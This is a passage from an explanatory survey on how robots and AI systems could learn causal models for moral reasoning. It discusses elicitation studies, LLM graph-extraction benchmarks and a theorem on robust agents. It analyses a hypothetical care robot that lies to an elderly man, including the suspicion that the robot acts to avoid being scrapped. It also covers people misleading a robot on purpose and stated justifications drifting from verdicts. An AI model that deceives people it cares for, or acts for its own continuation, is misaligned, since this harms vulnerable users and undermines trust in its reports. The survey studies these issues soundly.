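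The robot beeps at Anna, who stands still, and it runs into her. Under the first explanation, she would have stood still anyway, so the beep did not cause the collision. Under the second, she would have stepped aside if the robot had not beeped, so the beep was a but-for cause of her injury. Both explanations predict the same results for every group of people the robot could test. To choose between them, somebody would need to know more about how beeps affect people, such as whether Anna is easily startled.

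Some roboticists look for the causes of single events. *Robot Pouring* (2025) uses a definition of "probabilistic actual causation" to find out why a robot spilled something and how it should pour next time. A robot needs a causal model of pouring before it can use such a method.

### Experiments that could hurt somebody

A robot can intervene to settle questions that it can't settle by observation, but some interventions would be wrong. The delivery robot's coin toss could upset hundreds of people. To find out whether Mr. Smith's false belief is what motivates him, a robot would have to keep lying to him and sometimes let him see through the lie. To learn whether blocking a fire exit is dangerous, it would have to block one during a fire.

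The robot cannot rely on its ethical principles alone to rule out bad experiments. To judge an experiment, it needs a causal model that predicts the effects, and it would be running the experiment because it lacks that model. For example, an agent that learns about barriers by walking into them would also walk into a sleeping night guard to learn what happens.

In simulation, a robot arm can move at random without endangering people nearby. In *Learning Low-Level Causal Relations using a Simulated Robotic Arm*, Cibula, Kerzel and Farkaš (2024) had a simulated arm make 500,000 random movements, after which it could predict the position of its tip to within about 7 millimetres on average. But a simulator can show that an action hurts somebody only if its programmers have included that harm.

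Other experiments are safe enough to run in the real world. In Baldo and colleagues' simulation, the robot never flashed its light in a clear corridor, so the data could not show what effect that would have. They suggest letting it do so occasionally. A robot could also choose at random between two routes that people already consider acceptable. It would learn which route disturbs people less, but nothing about the actions that people had ruled out.

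## Robots that ask people what causes what

A robot that should not experiment on Mr. Smith could ask somebody who knows him. HERA's developers, Lindner and colleagues, had hoped that robots would learn causal models through dialogue. In the same year, they asked study participants to discuss with the robot IMMANUEL whether a lie was permissible in a given situation. IMMANUEL first signalled that it was unsure, then disagreed with the participant's view and asked for a justification.

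At first, participants who leaned towards utilitarian judgments were more certain of their view than those who leaned towards deontology, which judges acts by rules and duties rather than results. This difference had disappeared by the end of the conversation. People of both leanings argued both for and against the lie, and their arguments were so varied that Lindner and colleagues called for robots to represent moral reasons in finer detail.

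According to Lindner's list of publications, the developers meant IMMANUEL for research on "joint moral reasoning". In these conversations, however, the robot always disagreed with the participant, so its position depended on theirs. There is also no sign that anything people said could change its causal model.

To use such answers, the robot would have to work out which part of the model each one concerns. Suppose three people object to the lie told to Mr. Smith. One thinks lying is disrespectful, which concerns the utility of `lie`. Another thinks Mr. Smith would exercise if somebody kept him company, which adds an option and a causal link. The third suspects the robot only wants to stay out of the junkyard, which concerns its intentions. People could give any of these answers to "Why?", so researchers who build causal models from what people tell them usually ask narrower questions.

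### Explaining a lamp to a planner

In *Using Human-Guided Causal Knowledge for More Generalized Robot Task Planning* (2021), Tatlidil, Liu and colleagues wanted untrained people to explain an object well enough that a robot could assemble it, and could then assemble a different object that works in a similar way. They tested an online interface with nine undergraduates, using a desk lamp, a flashlight, a candle and a kerosene lamp.

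Participants saw a picture of an object with its parts labelled and typed in what each relevant part does. They then used a few fixed keywords to write rules stating which functions cause which effects. In the notation used for HERA's models, a rule for the desk lamp might look like this:

`light := provideElectricity and turnElectricityIntoLight`

The interface drew the rules as a graph, and a planner used the graph to score partly assembled lamps. Attaching a part made its functions true, and the planner received a reward when `light` became true. Participants could read the resulting plan and, if it was wrong, correct their rules.

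Next, they saw another object of the same type, such as the flashlight after the desk lamp. They could say which of the new parts performed which functions, but they could not change their rules. The rule above also works for a flashlight, where batteries provide the electricity.

Tatlidil and colleagues report that most participants produced reasonable models and that some worked for the second object, but give examples instead of success rates. One participant listed the lampshade's function, diffusing light, as a cause of light, although a shade can only diffuse light that already exists. The same person did not say which part of the flashlight turns electricity into light, so the planner could not finish. Others added an intermediate effect but forgot to give its cause.

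The instructions limited answers to functions that help to produce light. That is sensible for assembling a lamp, but it leaves out side effects. A model of a candle that followed these instructions perfectly would include the wax and the wick but not the risk of setting curtains on fire, so an ethical principle applied to that model would not rule out lighting the candle beneath them.

In *A Human-Centered Approach for Bootstrapping Causal Graph Creation*, Tram, Gutierrez and Beksi (2024) let an operator build a causal graph next to the robot. The operator wears an augmented-reality headset that shows the variables and arrows floating in the room, and adds, removes or reconnects them by hand. In a demonstration, a robot arm had to pick up objects and put them down elsewhere. The operator's graph had ten variables, including the object's weight and texture, the state of the gripper, and whether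 the attempt succeeded.

The arm consults the graph whenever it plans a movement. If a movement fails, it notifies the operator and asks whether to continue. The operator has to work out the cause. For instance, if the arm can lift everything except a cordless drill, the operator might suspect the drill's weight, set that variable to a particular value and see whether the arm does better.

Tram and colleagues did not test the system with users, so nobody knows how good other people's graphs would be. They also assumed no outside disturbances, such as a power failure, and acknowledge that a graph can oversimplify a real environment.

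### How accurate are people's graphs?

Tatlidil, Sloman and colleagues (2025), in *A comparison of methods to elicit causal structure*, compared ways of finding out what people believe about the causal structure of everyday objects. Some participants drew arrows between an object's parts on a screen. Others answered a series of questions, such as whether a desk lamp's bulb would still produce light if somebody removed the cord. If the answer was no, the researchers counted the cord as a cause of the light. These questions apply the but-for test using a person's judgment instead of a causal model.

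The researchers then compared people's graphs with ones they had agreed on themselves. The first experiment had 195 participants and four light sources, and the second had 233 participants and ten objects, most of them more complicated, such as a bicycle and a toilet.

| | Drawing | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: real links that people reported | 54% | 75% |
| Experiment 1: absent links that people reported | 12% | 18% |
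| Experiment 2: real links that people reported | 29% | 54% |
| Experiment 2: absent links that people reported | 9% | 23% |

People identified many more of the real links when asked the questions, probably because the questions made them consider every pair of parts. They also reported more false links. By a standard measure, they distinguished real links from absent ones better with the questions in both experiments, although in the second the advantage was statistically significant for only three of the ten objects.

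The measure does not take into account that most possible links are absent. Suppose an object has 100 possible links, ten of them real. At the rates in the second experiment, people answering questions would report about five real links and 21 false ones, while people drawing arrows would report about three real and eight false. People answering questions would identify more of the real links, but a smaller share of the links they reported would be real.

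An overlooked causal link can make a means look like a side effect, and a false link can do the reverse, so either error can change a moral verdict.

Asking about every pair also takes a long time, because an object with N parts requires N² questions, or 144 for the twelve-part bicycle. *Structural vs. Functional Causal Models for Robotic Planning* (Kim, 2025) compares both methods with a third, hierarchical one, and examines whether people use different causal models to assemble an object and to find a fault in it.

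Flawed models can still be useful to a robot. Basu, Tatlidil and colleagues (2025) collected causal models from people online and gave them to a simulated robot as rough starting assumptions. On average, this doubled the robot's reward in assembly tasks and multiplied it by 1.4 in troubleshooting. Higger, Basu and colleagues (2026) later tested a robot that helps people find faults. The robot worked more efficiently when it had causal models of the objects, and people considered it more intelligent.

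A wrong causal link in a robot's model of a lamp is fairly easy to notice, because the lamp stays dark. A mistake about Mr. Smith's motivation is harder to notice, because he may still do his exercises every morning even if the robot is wrong about why.

### Learning a new fact from a conversation

With both the lamp interface and the headset, a person must decide what the robot needs to know. *Interactive Learning of State Representation through Natural Language Instruction and Explanation* (Gao, She and Chai, 2017) describes a robot that detects a gap in its action model and asks about it.

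In one example, a person teaches the robot to heat water. The instructions are to move a cup to the oven, turn the oven on and then off, and move the cup to a table. The robot can't represent temperature, so the only lasting change it can detect is that the cup is now on the table.

The robot then plans its own way of reaching that final state and finds that it could skip the oven entirely. It tells the person this and asks what the extra actions are for. The person explains that they make the water hot. The robot asks whether pressing the oven button causes this, and whether the water has to be in the oven first. After two yeses, it adds a fact for high temperature and a conditional effect to its action model:

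`pressOvenButton: if the oven is off and x is in it, x becomes hot`

SAM, the algorithm that learned to load a truck, could only learn about facts already in its recordings. In Gao and colleagues' design, a person supplies a new fact, and the robot needs only one lesson. But they had not yet evaluated the design, and the robot would still have to learn to recognise hot water with its sensors.

The same method might add knowledge of some harms to the model. If the instructions included waiting two minutes before picking up the cup, the robot would find that step unnecessary as well. Asking about it could teach the robot that a hot cup burns people. The robot would not learn about dangers that the instructor did not think of or avoided without mentioning.

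*Continual Robot Skill and Task Learning via Dialogue* (Gu, Kondepudi and colleagues, 2024) tests a robot that asks for help. The robot compares the description of each skill it needs with the skills it already has, and if none is similar enough, it asks the user to demonstrate. In a study with 16 people, users steered its arm to teach it to spread butter or pour pepper. When they returned at least a day later, it performed the new skills every time and completed 87.5 percent of the sandwiches. It learned how to spread butter but not what doing so can cause, such as a reaction in somebody with a milk allergy.

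### Choosing what to ask

A robot could save people time by observing first and asking only about what it can't work out from its data. Umeå University's *ROCC robots with causal capabilities* describes a project based on this idea. Its example is a supermarket where ice cream sales and electricity consumption both rise on hot days. People can easily tell a robot that neither causes the other.

The delivery robot in the corridor could use the same approach to narrow down its three possible graphs. It could ask someone who had stopped, "Would you have stopped if I hadn't come so close?" A "no" would support the graph in which the robot is to blame.

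Algorithms can also choose the questions. The algorithm in *Expert-Aided Causal Discovery of Ancestral Graphs* (2023) considers four possible answers for each pair of variables: no link, an arrow in either direction, or a hidden common cause. It estimates how much uncertainty would remain after each answer, allowing for mistakes by the expert, and asks about the pair for which it expects the least uncertainty to remain. The method in *Causal Preference Elicitation* (2026) starts with probabilities calculated from data and selects the question with the highest expected information gain. In the paper's experiments, this moved the probabilities towards the true graph substantially faster. These algorithms consult experts and do not control robots, but a robot could use them.

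### What to ask Mr. Smith's daughter

Suppose the care robot has told its story about the junkyard, and Mr. Smith has exercised. The robot considers two equations equally likely:

`motivated := falseBelief`

`motivated := lie`

It can hardly ask Mr. Smith, because the question would give away the lie. It asks his daughter instead.

The robot first asks, "Does my story make your father exercise?" and she says yes. Her answer is correct but doesn't help, because the lie leads to exercise under both equations. *Dynamic Expert-Guided Model Averaging for Causal Discovery* (2026) treats this as a normal limitation of human advice. The simulated expert in its experiments reports a causal link whenever a chain of arrows connects two variables, even if no arrow connects them directly.

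Asking about the order of the variables would not help either, because the order "lie, false belief, motivation" fits both equations. The robot has to ask about an individual arrow. *Causal Discovery Should Embrace the Wisdom of the Crowd* (2026) compares questions about order with questions about arrows, which are riskier when experts can make mistakes because the answers can form a loop.

It therefore asks, "If I had told him the story and he hadn't believed it, would he still have exercised?" This is HERA's intervention on `falseBelief` in ordinary language. The table shows four possible answers and what they would mean for the lie:

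| The daughter's answer | Change to the model | Utilitarian principle | Double effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| "No. He only does it because he thinks they'll scrap you." | `motivated := falseBelief` | Permits | Forbids |
| "Yes. He'd be touched that you went to so much trouble." | `motivated := lie` | Permits | Permits |
| "Yes. He'd exercise even if you said nothing." | `motivated := true` | Forbids | Forbids |
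| "You shouldn't lie to him at all." | `lie` gets a utility of −1 | Permits | Forbids |

If he would exercise even if the robot said nothing, the lie only gives him a false belief. Refraining then has a total utility of 5, and lying has 4. When she says that the robot should not lie at all, she is not answering the question, and the robot would have to recognise this and change a moral value instead of an equation.

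A utilitarian robot would lie under either of the original equations. However, Wächter and Lindner (2018), in *An Explorative Comparison of Blame Attributions to Companion Robots Across Various Moral Dilemmas*, suggest that rules or values may suit companion robots better than utilitarian calculation. Their opening example is a robot much like Mr. Smith's, which cooks healthy food for an elderly man and exercises with him. Whether a robot that follows double effect may lie depends on the daughter's answer.

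She might be mistaken, so the robot could treat her answer as evidence, as it treated praise and punishment in the "cake or death" problem. If it assumes she is right 80 percent of the time, a plain "no" raises the probability it assigns to `motivated := falseBelief` from 0.5 to 0.8 and lowers the probability it assigns to double effect permitting the lie from 0.5 to 0.2.

Two equally likely possibilities have an uncertainty of 1 bit, and probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 have an uncertainty of about 0.72 bits, so the robot's expected information gain is about 0.28 bits. The robot would gain no information by asking whether the story makes Mr. Smith exercise.

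But the most informative question is not always the most important one morally. The robot might be just as unsure whether exercise improves Mr. Smith's appetite, and asking could also yield 0.28 bits. If appetite has no utility in the model, though, the answer would not change any verdict. A robot built for moral judgment should first ask about arrows that could change a verdict, such as those leading from a harm to a benefit.

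The robot could ask about the false belief only because its model already had a variable for it. A robot that had learned `lie → exercises → healthy` from its sensors would need to start with a more open question, such as "Why does he exercise after I tell him the story?" If the daughter mentioned what her father believed, the robot could add a variable for it, as Gao and colleagues' robot did for temperature, but somebody would still have to tell it that false beliefs are bad.

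### When people leave things out, disagree or mislead

People seldom mention what seems obvious to them. Few would think to tell a smart home that smoke is hard to see through. Systematic questions about a list of variables help people remember links between those variables, but not variables missing from the list.

People also disagree, and combining their answers helps only if they make different mistakes. If three people are each right 80 percent of the time and err independently, their agreement raises the probability that an equation is correct from 0.5 to about 0.98. In their 2021 paper, Tatlidil and colleagues planned to combine many people's models, hoping for this kind of improvement. But if all three people have heard the same story from Mr. Smith, their agreement is little better evidence than one person's answer.

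In Tatlidil and colleagues' 2025 experiments, drawing and answering questions produced very different graphs, so the researchers think that people may not have a fixed causal model in mind and may construct one in response to the task. A robot's choice of question could therefore influence the model it gets as well as reveal what people know.

Finally, people may mislead a robot on purpose. *Towards Unifying the Descriptive and Prescriptive for Machine Ethics* (Olson, 2022) discusses this risk for moral norms. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay on the day of its release because it had started repeating abuse it learned from people on Twitter. Olson argues that any system that learns its norms only from what people say or do depends on "epistemic luck". If its moral beliefs are true, that is only because it happened to learn from good examples, and bad examples would have taught it the opposite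 just as easily.

Olson proposes giving these systems a few moral first principles, such as not harming others. A system would accept a learned moral norm as its own only if it could justify the norm by one of these principles. If a Twitter user said that people should hate some group, the system could record this as the user's belief without adopting it. Conventions, such as wearing a suit to a meeting, don't need this justification, because a system can learn them only from other people.

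Olson also suggests a test based on research into how children distinguish morality from convention. Developers would train a system on ordinary moral judgments, then on the same judgments reversed, and question it after each stage. The system should reverse its judgments about conventions, such as those about suits, but not about hitting people with a bat.

The "cake or death" robot would fail this test, because enough praise for killing would teach it that deaths are good. Its designers could follow Olson's advice by giving death a fixed negative value and letting the robot learn only about cake.

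Olson takes seriously the objection that the first principles also come from people, in this case the system's designers. The system's moral beliefs would then still depend on luck in who designed it. Olson replies that very abstract principles depend less on the views of one society, but accepts that the problem needs more thought. Abstract principles also leave open what counts as harm in a particular case.

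Olson would let a system learn causal relations from data, and keeps this separate from learning moral norms. For example, the system could learn from experience that hitting people with a bat injures them, without changing its principle against harm.

But fixed principles do not protect a robot from false causal claims. Mr. Smith's daughter may be so pleased with his progress that she wants the lies to continue. If she told the robot that her father would exercise even if he didn't believe the story, the principle of double effect would permit the lie, and she would not have to convince the robot that it is acceptable to use harm as a means. The robot could check her claim only if he stopped believing the story.

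## Language models that turn a description into a causal model

Mr. Smith's daughter helped the robot with one arrow in a causal model that somebody had already written. A language model, a program that learns to write text from huge amounts of existing text, might draft the whole causal model from a description in ordinary English. People would then only have to correct the draft.

### From a paragraph to a verdict

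In this method, a language model translates a problem into a formal language, and a conventional reasoning program solves it. In *Intermediate Languages Matter* (2025), the prompt contains a general instruction and one example of a translated problem, which the language model imitates. According to *DeonticBench* (2026), this method is common. Researchers have used it with Prolog, a language for logic programs, and with PDDL, the usual language for planners' action models.

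For moral judgments, the example in the prompt could be HERA's file for the trolley case. The new description might be of a robot that falsely tells Mr. Smith it will end up in the junkyard. He believes the robot, feels motivated, exercises and becomes healthier. The language model would have to name the options and the four consequences, write `motivated := falseBelief` and the other three equations, assign the utilities and list what the robot intended. HERA's model checker would then apply the principle of double effect, and the lie would fail condition 4 because the false belief is a harmful means.

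No published system appears to turn a description into a file with actions, structural equations, intentions and utilities that a program like HERA could check, though researchers have built some of the parts.

One difficulty is that people rarely describe every step. A sentence such as "the lie got Mr. Smith to exercise" leaves out his false belief, which the language model would have to add.

### Dilemmas from four novels

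The nearest work is *Consistency Is Not Validity* (De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet, 2026), which used Google's Gemma-4 31B to find moral dilemmas in four novels, including *Les Misérables* and *Moby-Dick*. The dilemmas were meant for training a smaller language model to argue. For each one, Gemma wrote a summary and translated the facts and two competing duties into logic. The solver Z3 then checked whether the facts were compatible with each duty separately but not with both together, which would rule out a compromise. Of 185 dilemmas, 156 passed.

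The prompt included an example about a man who steals bread for his sister's starving child. With the names shortened, it looks like this:

`facts: childStarving and not legalMeans and breadStolen`

`duty of compassion: if childStarving then breadStolen`

`duty to obey the law: not breadStolen`

None of these lines is a causal link. The duty of compassion resembles a structural equation, but it states what should happen when a child is starving, not what starvation brings about. The example doesn't even have a variable for whether the child gets anything to eat. A HERA model would need equations such as these:

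`breadTaken := steal`

`childEats := breadTaken`

`bakerLosesMoney := breadTaken`

The language model would also have to assign the negative utility to a variable. If the baker's lost money has it, the harm is a side effect, because the child would still eat if somebody paid for the loaf, but if the missing loaf has it, the harm is a means to feeding the child. The smart home example had the same problem with its lights and electricity.

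The bread example also fails the researchers' own test. Z3 would reject it because the example lists the theft among the facts, which contradicts the duty to obey the law. Deleting `breadStolen` from the facts would fix this. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues found similar mistakes among 130 dilemmas that a language model had invented without drawing on a novel. Of these, 101 passed, 20 allowed both duties to be met, and nine were unusable, mostly because one duty contradicted the facts.

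They acknowledge that Z3 checks the translation, not the story. Their format also cannot express that one duty outweighs another, which is what many dilemmas are about.

### Rules for merging into traffic

Rehan, Ghahremani and colleagues do ask a language model for causes, but they use them to write driving rules. *Towards Neuro-symbolic Causal Rule Synthesis, Verification, and Evaluation* (2026) describes their method. A person states a goal, such as merging into heavy traffic, and GPT-4o Mini, a small OpenAI model, lists conditions that would bring it about, combines those that overlap and translates the rest into logic. It also judges which conditions are necessary and which combinations are sufficient. A further stage is meant to check the rules for errors of form, contradictions and safety, but the paper reports no results for it.

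For the merging goal, GPT-4o Mini reduced eight conditions to four, which concerned the driver's control, the car's speed, the distance to other cars and the state of the traffic. It classified only control and speed as necessary when it assessed each condition by itself, but all four when it removed conditions from the full set one at a time. Rehan and colleagues explain that some conditions become necessary only in combination. But each of the "minimal necessary sets" they list for this goal contains a single condition, so distance, for example, is classed as both necessary and unnecessary.

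One of the translated rules is grammatical but has a different fault. It is supposed to represent having enough distance to merge, and in English it reads "if traffic is not dense, there is a safe distance in front and behind". The rule doesn't apply to heavy traffic, which was the situation in question, and it is false whenever somebody tailgates on a quiet road.

### An agent, a patient and a harm

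A simpler template would leave less for a language model to fill in. Varshney (2026), in *An Algebraic Exposition of the Theory of Dyadic Morality*, puts a psychological theory by Kurt Gray and others into mathematical form. According to the theory, people understand every wrong as an intentional agent harming a vulnerable "patient", meaning whoever is on the receiving end. Varshney suggests that a language model could find the agent, patient and harm in a description and rate the agent's intentionality, the patient's vulnerability and how far the action caused the harm. A formula would then calculate how wrong the act seems:

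`wrongness = k × (intentionality × vulnerability × causality)^α`

The number k is larger for acts that people consider especially outrageous, and α reflects how sensitive a community is to wrongdoing. If both are 1, and the language model rates the robot's intentionality at 0.9, Mr. Smith's vulnerability at 0.8 and the causal link at 0.5, the lie scores 0.36. Smashing a rock scores 0, because a rock cannot suffer.

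Varshney uses the same structural equations for every case. Suffering depends on the action and the patient's vulnerability, and wrongness depends on suffering and intentionality. The equations do not represent how a benefit comes about. The two versions of Mr. Smith's case have the same agent, patient and harm, so their scores would differ only if the language model had already rated them differently.

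The formula is also meant to reproduce people's judgments, including their tendency to see a bad result as intended. Varshney therefore adds an arrow from suffering back to intentionality, and acknowledges that this makes the model no longer strictly causal. Varshney reports no experiments, but the model may predict whom people will blame. However, a robot that used it to decide what to do would copy the bias that Knobe found.

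### Well-formed models and correct ones

A model is well formed if it follows the rules of its format, and correct if it describes the situation accurately. Software can check whether a model is well formed. It could reject a draft that contained a loop or an intention that the action cannot influence, and it would have detected that the printed smart-home model had no equation for `danger`. But passing this check doesn't make a model correct. Both versions of Mr. Smith's model would pass, and so would a model of a burning house that leaves out the smoke.

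A robot could ask a language model for several drafts. Suppose seven out of ten contain `motivated := falseBelief` and three contain `motivated := lie`. The robot could treat the drafts as a doxastic model with probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, and its degree of belief that double effect permits the lie would be 0.3. This is more cautious than trusting a single draft. However, the proportions measure how often the language model writes each equation, which may have little to do with how likely the equation is to be true, and all ten drafts could contain the same mistake.

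### Early tests with stories

Fränken and colleagues worked in the opposite direction, giving GPT-4 causal graphs to turn into stories about moral dilemmas. When the harm was a means to the benefit, the graph was a chain from the action through the harm to the benefit. When the harm was a side effect, separate arrows ran from the action to the harm and to the benefit. GPT-4 did not reliably distinguish means from side effects, so the researchers had it write each kind separately, with people supervising that stage.

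The classification of even a finished story can be debatable. In one story classified as harm used as a means, Noor, an architect, renovates a park, and residents are disappointed to lose access to it for a while. The renovation may require closing the park, but it doesn't require the residents' disappointment. The park would still improve if they didn't mind, so under HERA's test their disappointment would be a side effect.

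In *MoCa*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2023) took 144 stories about causes and 62 about moral permissibility from psychology papers. They asked 25 people about each story and recorded the majority answer, or "ambiguous" if opinion was divided. GPT-4 matched these answers more often than the other models did, but only on 43 percent of the causal stories and 42 percent of the moral ones. People were divided on 29 of the 62 moral stories, so always answering "ambiguous" would have scored 47 percent. These models are now very old, and their results are weak evidence about current ones.

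One of the stories shows why agreeing with people is not quite the right goal for this task anyway. A merry-go-round horse can support one child. Suzy is already on it when Billy, who is not allowed to, climbs on as well, and the horse breaks. People tend to say that Billy caused this. A structural equation treats the children alike:

`horseBreaks := suzyOn and billyOn`

The horse would have survived if either child had not been involved, so both are but-for causes. A language model that had learned to answer exactly as people do might draw an arrow to the horse's death only from Billy.

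### Finding the arrows in a text

More recent studies measure how well language models extract causal graphs. Most report an F1 score, which ranges from 0 to 1 and is high only if a program finds most of what it should and adds little that is wrong.

Saklad, Chadha and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Infer Causal Relationships from Real-World Text?*, used 292 academic papers that each contained a causal diagram. The diagrams had an average of 25 variables and 37 links. The researchers removed the diagram from each paper, told a language model how many variables to find, and asked it to reconstruct the diagram from the text. Another language model scored the results. In a later version of the study with newer models, Claude Opus 4.5 did best, with an F1 score of 0.535.

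The models seldom reversed an arrow. Between 85 and 90 percent of the links they proposed had some support in the text, but only 17 to 33 percent matched the diagram. Giving them the names of all the variables hardly helped, which suggests that identifying the links was the main difficulty. They did about twice as well on papers that mentioned nearly all the variables as on those that mentioned the fewest.

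One paper described sunshine, rainfall and farmland as the basic conditions for agriculture, and its diagram had arrows from all three to grain output. The model DeepSeek R1 included rainfall in its reasoning but left both rainfall and sunshine out of its graph. It linked farmland to cash crops instead of grain.

The low scores partly reflect a hard standard. Two experts could draw different diagrams from the same paper, and a link that the original authors left out is not necessarily false. Saklad and colleagues also gave the models no examples in the prompt, and examples might have helped.

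Scores are higher on easier material. In *NoisyCausal* (2026), GPT-4 extracted graphs from 1,000 test texts and did well when the texts were clean, but the results depended on distracting information and on the wording of the prompt. *Large Language Models for Causal Relations Extraction in Social Media* (2026) used posts about two hurricanes, Irma and Harvey, with a list of possible variables in the prompt. These are the best results, although the studies did not all calculate F1 in the same way:

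| Text | Were the variables supplied? | Best model | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean test texts | No | GPT-4 | Above 0.85 |
| Posts about hurricanes | Yes, as a list to choose from | Grok 4.3 | 0.71 and 0.75 |
| Academic papers | Only how many | Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.535 |
| Academic papers | Yes | Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.551 |

A language model can score fairly well and still make an error that matters morally. Suppose it drafts a causal model of Mr. Smith's case and makes one mistake, drawing the arrow to `motivated` from the lie instead of from the false belief. Three of its four arrows are correct, and it has found three of the four real ones, so its F1 score for arrows is 0.75. Double effect now permits the lie. If its only mistake were drawing the arrow to `healthy` from `motivated` instead of from `exercises`, the score would also be 0.75, but double effect would still forbid the lie. To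 evaluate the pipeline for moral judgment, researchers would also need to count how often mistakes change the verdict.

### Noticing what matters

The language model must also decide which facts in the description should become variables. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar (2026), in *Beyond Verdicts*, call this skill "moral sensitivity" and found that researchers had hardly tested it under realistic conditions. Of the 69 papers they surveyed on the moral competence of language models, almost all used scenarios with the morally relevant facts already selected, and only one supplied a raw stream of information. Three tested whether a model could recognise that it needed more information before judging.

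A trolley problem contains little besides the relevant facts, but a care robot would have to pick out the false belief from irrelevant details such as the furniture, the weather and Mr. Smith's breakfast. *Discerning What Matters* (2025) therefore presents new scenarios that mix relevant facts with irrelevant ones, and examines whether the usual tests overstate language models' abilities.

*A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) tested eight current models on cases with and without irrelevant information. Adding irrelevant information often changed how many morally relevant features a model listed, but the lists stayed similar in meaning. These results are more encouraging than those of most recent research, which the paper says had found the models' moral sensitivity lacking.

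This method does not require deciding which list is right, which is useful where people disagree. But a model could pass by leaving out the same thing every time. If it never listed smoke, adding a paragraph about the curtains would not reveal the omission.

### Asking for the verdict directly

A language model can also judge a case without anyone writing down a causal model. Researchers usually test language models this way, and all but one of the papers in Snoswell and colleagues' survey evaluate verdicts.

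The argument for doing so is that HERA's format creates many of the problems described so far. Somebody has to decide whether "is hit" and "dies" are one variable, or whether a lamp's harm lies in the light or the electricity. A language model can take a description as it stands, and is unlikely to advise against turning on the lights if asked what to do in a house fire at night. Fränken and colleagues found that even GPT-4 and Claude-2, without being given a graph, judged harm more severely when it was a means to an end.

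But a good answer about a story is weak evidence of how a model will behave. Snoswell and colleagues point out that a language model's understanding of moral concepts does not predict whether it will act on them. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) treats observed failures as evidence that current models lack robust moral competence, even if their answers can seem appropriate or persuasive.

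De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues show how easily a model can seem to improve without doing so. They trained a version of Gemma-4 with 4.5 billion effective parameters on the dilemmas from the novels, rewarding it for arguments that it rated as good. Training reduced how often it changed its verdict on ambiguous cases when the options were reordered, from 14.3 to 6.6 percent. But when each side of the same conflict told the story, it sided with the narrator both times in 44 percent of cases, compared with 45.3 percent before training. Its accuracy in identifying the morals of fables fell from 56.5 to 53.4 percent. This model is small and each version was trained only once, so larger models might do better.

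Writing down a causal model might not remove this bias. If Mr. Smith's daughter described the case so that the lie seemed harmless, a language model could build her framing into the equations.

### What a robust agent must have learned

Richens and Everitt (2024) proved in *Robust agents learn causal world models* that an agent that keeps making good decisions when its environment changes in enough different ways must have learned an approximate causal model of that environment, however its developers built or trained it. This suggests that the choice between a causal model and direct judgment may be less stark than it seems.

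In their setting, the agent makes one decision, and its utility depends on that decision and on the environment. The changes are interventions that fix, shift or flip a variable's value, or do so with some probability. The agent is told which intervention occurred but cannot retrain. Its "regret" is the expected utility of the best possible decision minus the expected utility of the decision it made.

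A small example gives the idea of the proof. Suppose Alfred only has to decide whether to carry an umbrella. Carrying it is worth 1 if it rains and −1 if it stays dry, and leaving it at home is worth 0, so he should carry it if the chance of rain is above one half. We tell him that a machine will make it rain with probability q and will otherwise leave the weather alone. As we raise q, he begins to carry the umbrella at 0.375. If p is the chance of rain without the machine, then:

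`0.375 + (1 − 0.375) × p = 0.5`

This gives p = 0.2, so we have learned from Alfred's decisions how likely he thinks natural rain is. We then tell him that somebody has also cleared away the clouds, and he waits until q reaches 0.5. That gives p = 0, meaning he thinks it cannot rain naturally without clouds. Finally, we tell him that the clouds are back but somebody has moved the needle of his barometer. He switches at 0.375 again, so his model has an arrow from clouds to rain but none from the barometer to rain.

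Richens and Everitt show that enough questions of this kind reveal the graph and the probabilities for every variable that influences the utility, including variables the agent cannot observe. The result is exact if the agent always makes the best possible decisions. If its decisions fall slightly short of that, the probabilities are slightly off and weak arrows may be missing. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that an agent with an accurate causal model can find good decisions after such changes.

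An agent still has to solve the problem of causal discovery despite the theorem. The delivery robot's 1,000 encounters fitted three different graphs, so unless its designers added further assumptions about the causes, no training method could use those records alone to produce an agent that reliably copes with interventions.

The proof requires that the best decision depend on what the environment is like, and it excludes rare cases in which the numbers balance so exactly that a variable has no effect on expected utility. The agent must also cope with interventions on every variable in the environment. This is a demanding requirement, and good verdicts on a set of moral stories do not show that an agent meets it.

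The theorems also require that the agent's decision not influence any of the environmental variables on which its utility depends. Alfred's umbrella meets this condition because it has no effect on the rain, but the robot's lie violates it by changing what Mr. Smith believes and then what he does. The condition is particularly awkward for machine ethics because HERA's models focus on such effects. Richens and Everitt say that it mainly simplifies the proofs, and they expect the theorems to extend to decisions that change the environment.

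Finally, the theorem covers only variables that influence the agent's utility, so the agent's causal model may leave out harms that have no effect on that utility. A Sokoban player that scores points for crates can be perfectly robust without modelling a cat's death, as long as the cat does not affect the score.

Within these limits, Richens and Everitt see their result as encouraging for ethical methods that rely on formal definitions of intention, harm and deception. These definitions need causal models, which critics doubt anyone can obtain in practice. If a sufficiently capable agent must already have such a model, its developers could extract it. In simulations, Richens and Everitt extracted causal models from agents in small, randomly generated environments.

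### Checking a model that nobody wrote down

An implicit causal model is hard to inspect. The theorem shows that the agent's decisions contain the same information as a causal model, but not where to find the arrows in a neural network. To check condition 4 of double effect, somebody would need to know what the agent expects to happen without each harm, for example if Mr. Smith does not believe the lie. HERA can calculate this from the equations.

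A language model can be asked to explain its verdict, but the explanation may not be the real reason. By contrast, when HERA reports that a lie fails condition 4, that condition did produce the verdict. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues applied their training only to a language model's visible answers, not to the reasoning it wrote beforehand, and the overlap in wording between the answers and the reasoning then fell by 35 percent. They note that this overlap does not measure whether an explanation is faithful, but warn that the stated justification could become separated from the verdict.

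Some researchers want to combine both approaches. *Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE* (2026) describes an agent that can make decisions with the help of a neural network, whose behavior is difficult or impossible to guarantee. A separate component, the Guard, uses formal rules to check whether each proposed action is permissible. In one example, a user tells a therapy chatbot that they plan to go to the park and hurt themselves, and asks it not to intervene. The chatbot proposes to phone a certain number to report this.

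The Guard can check the call against a rule, but it may need a neural network to interpret what it observes, such as the message. A pipeline that turns a description into a causal model would have the same weakness, because a language model that writes equations is as hard to inspect as one that gives verdicts.

People can still correct the equations, no matter how the language model arrived at them. For example, Mr. Smith's daughter can say that her father would stay in his armchair if he saw through the story, even if she doesn't understand neural networks.

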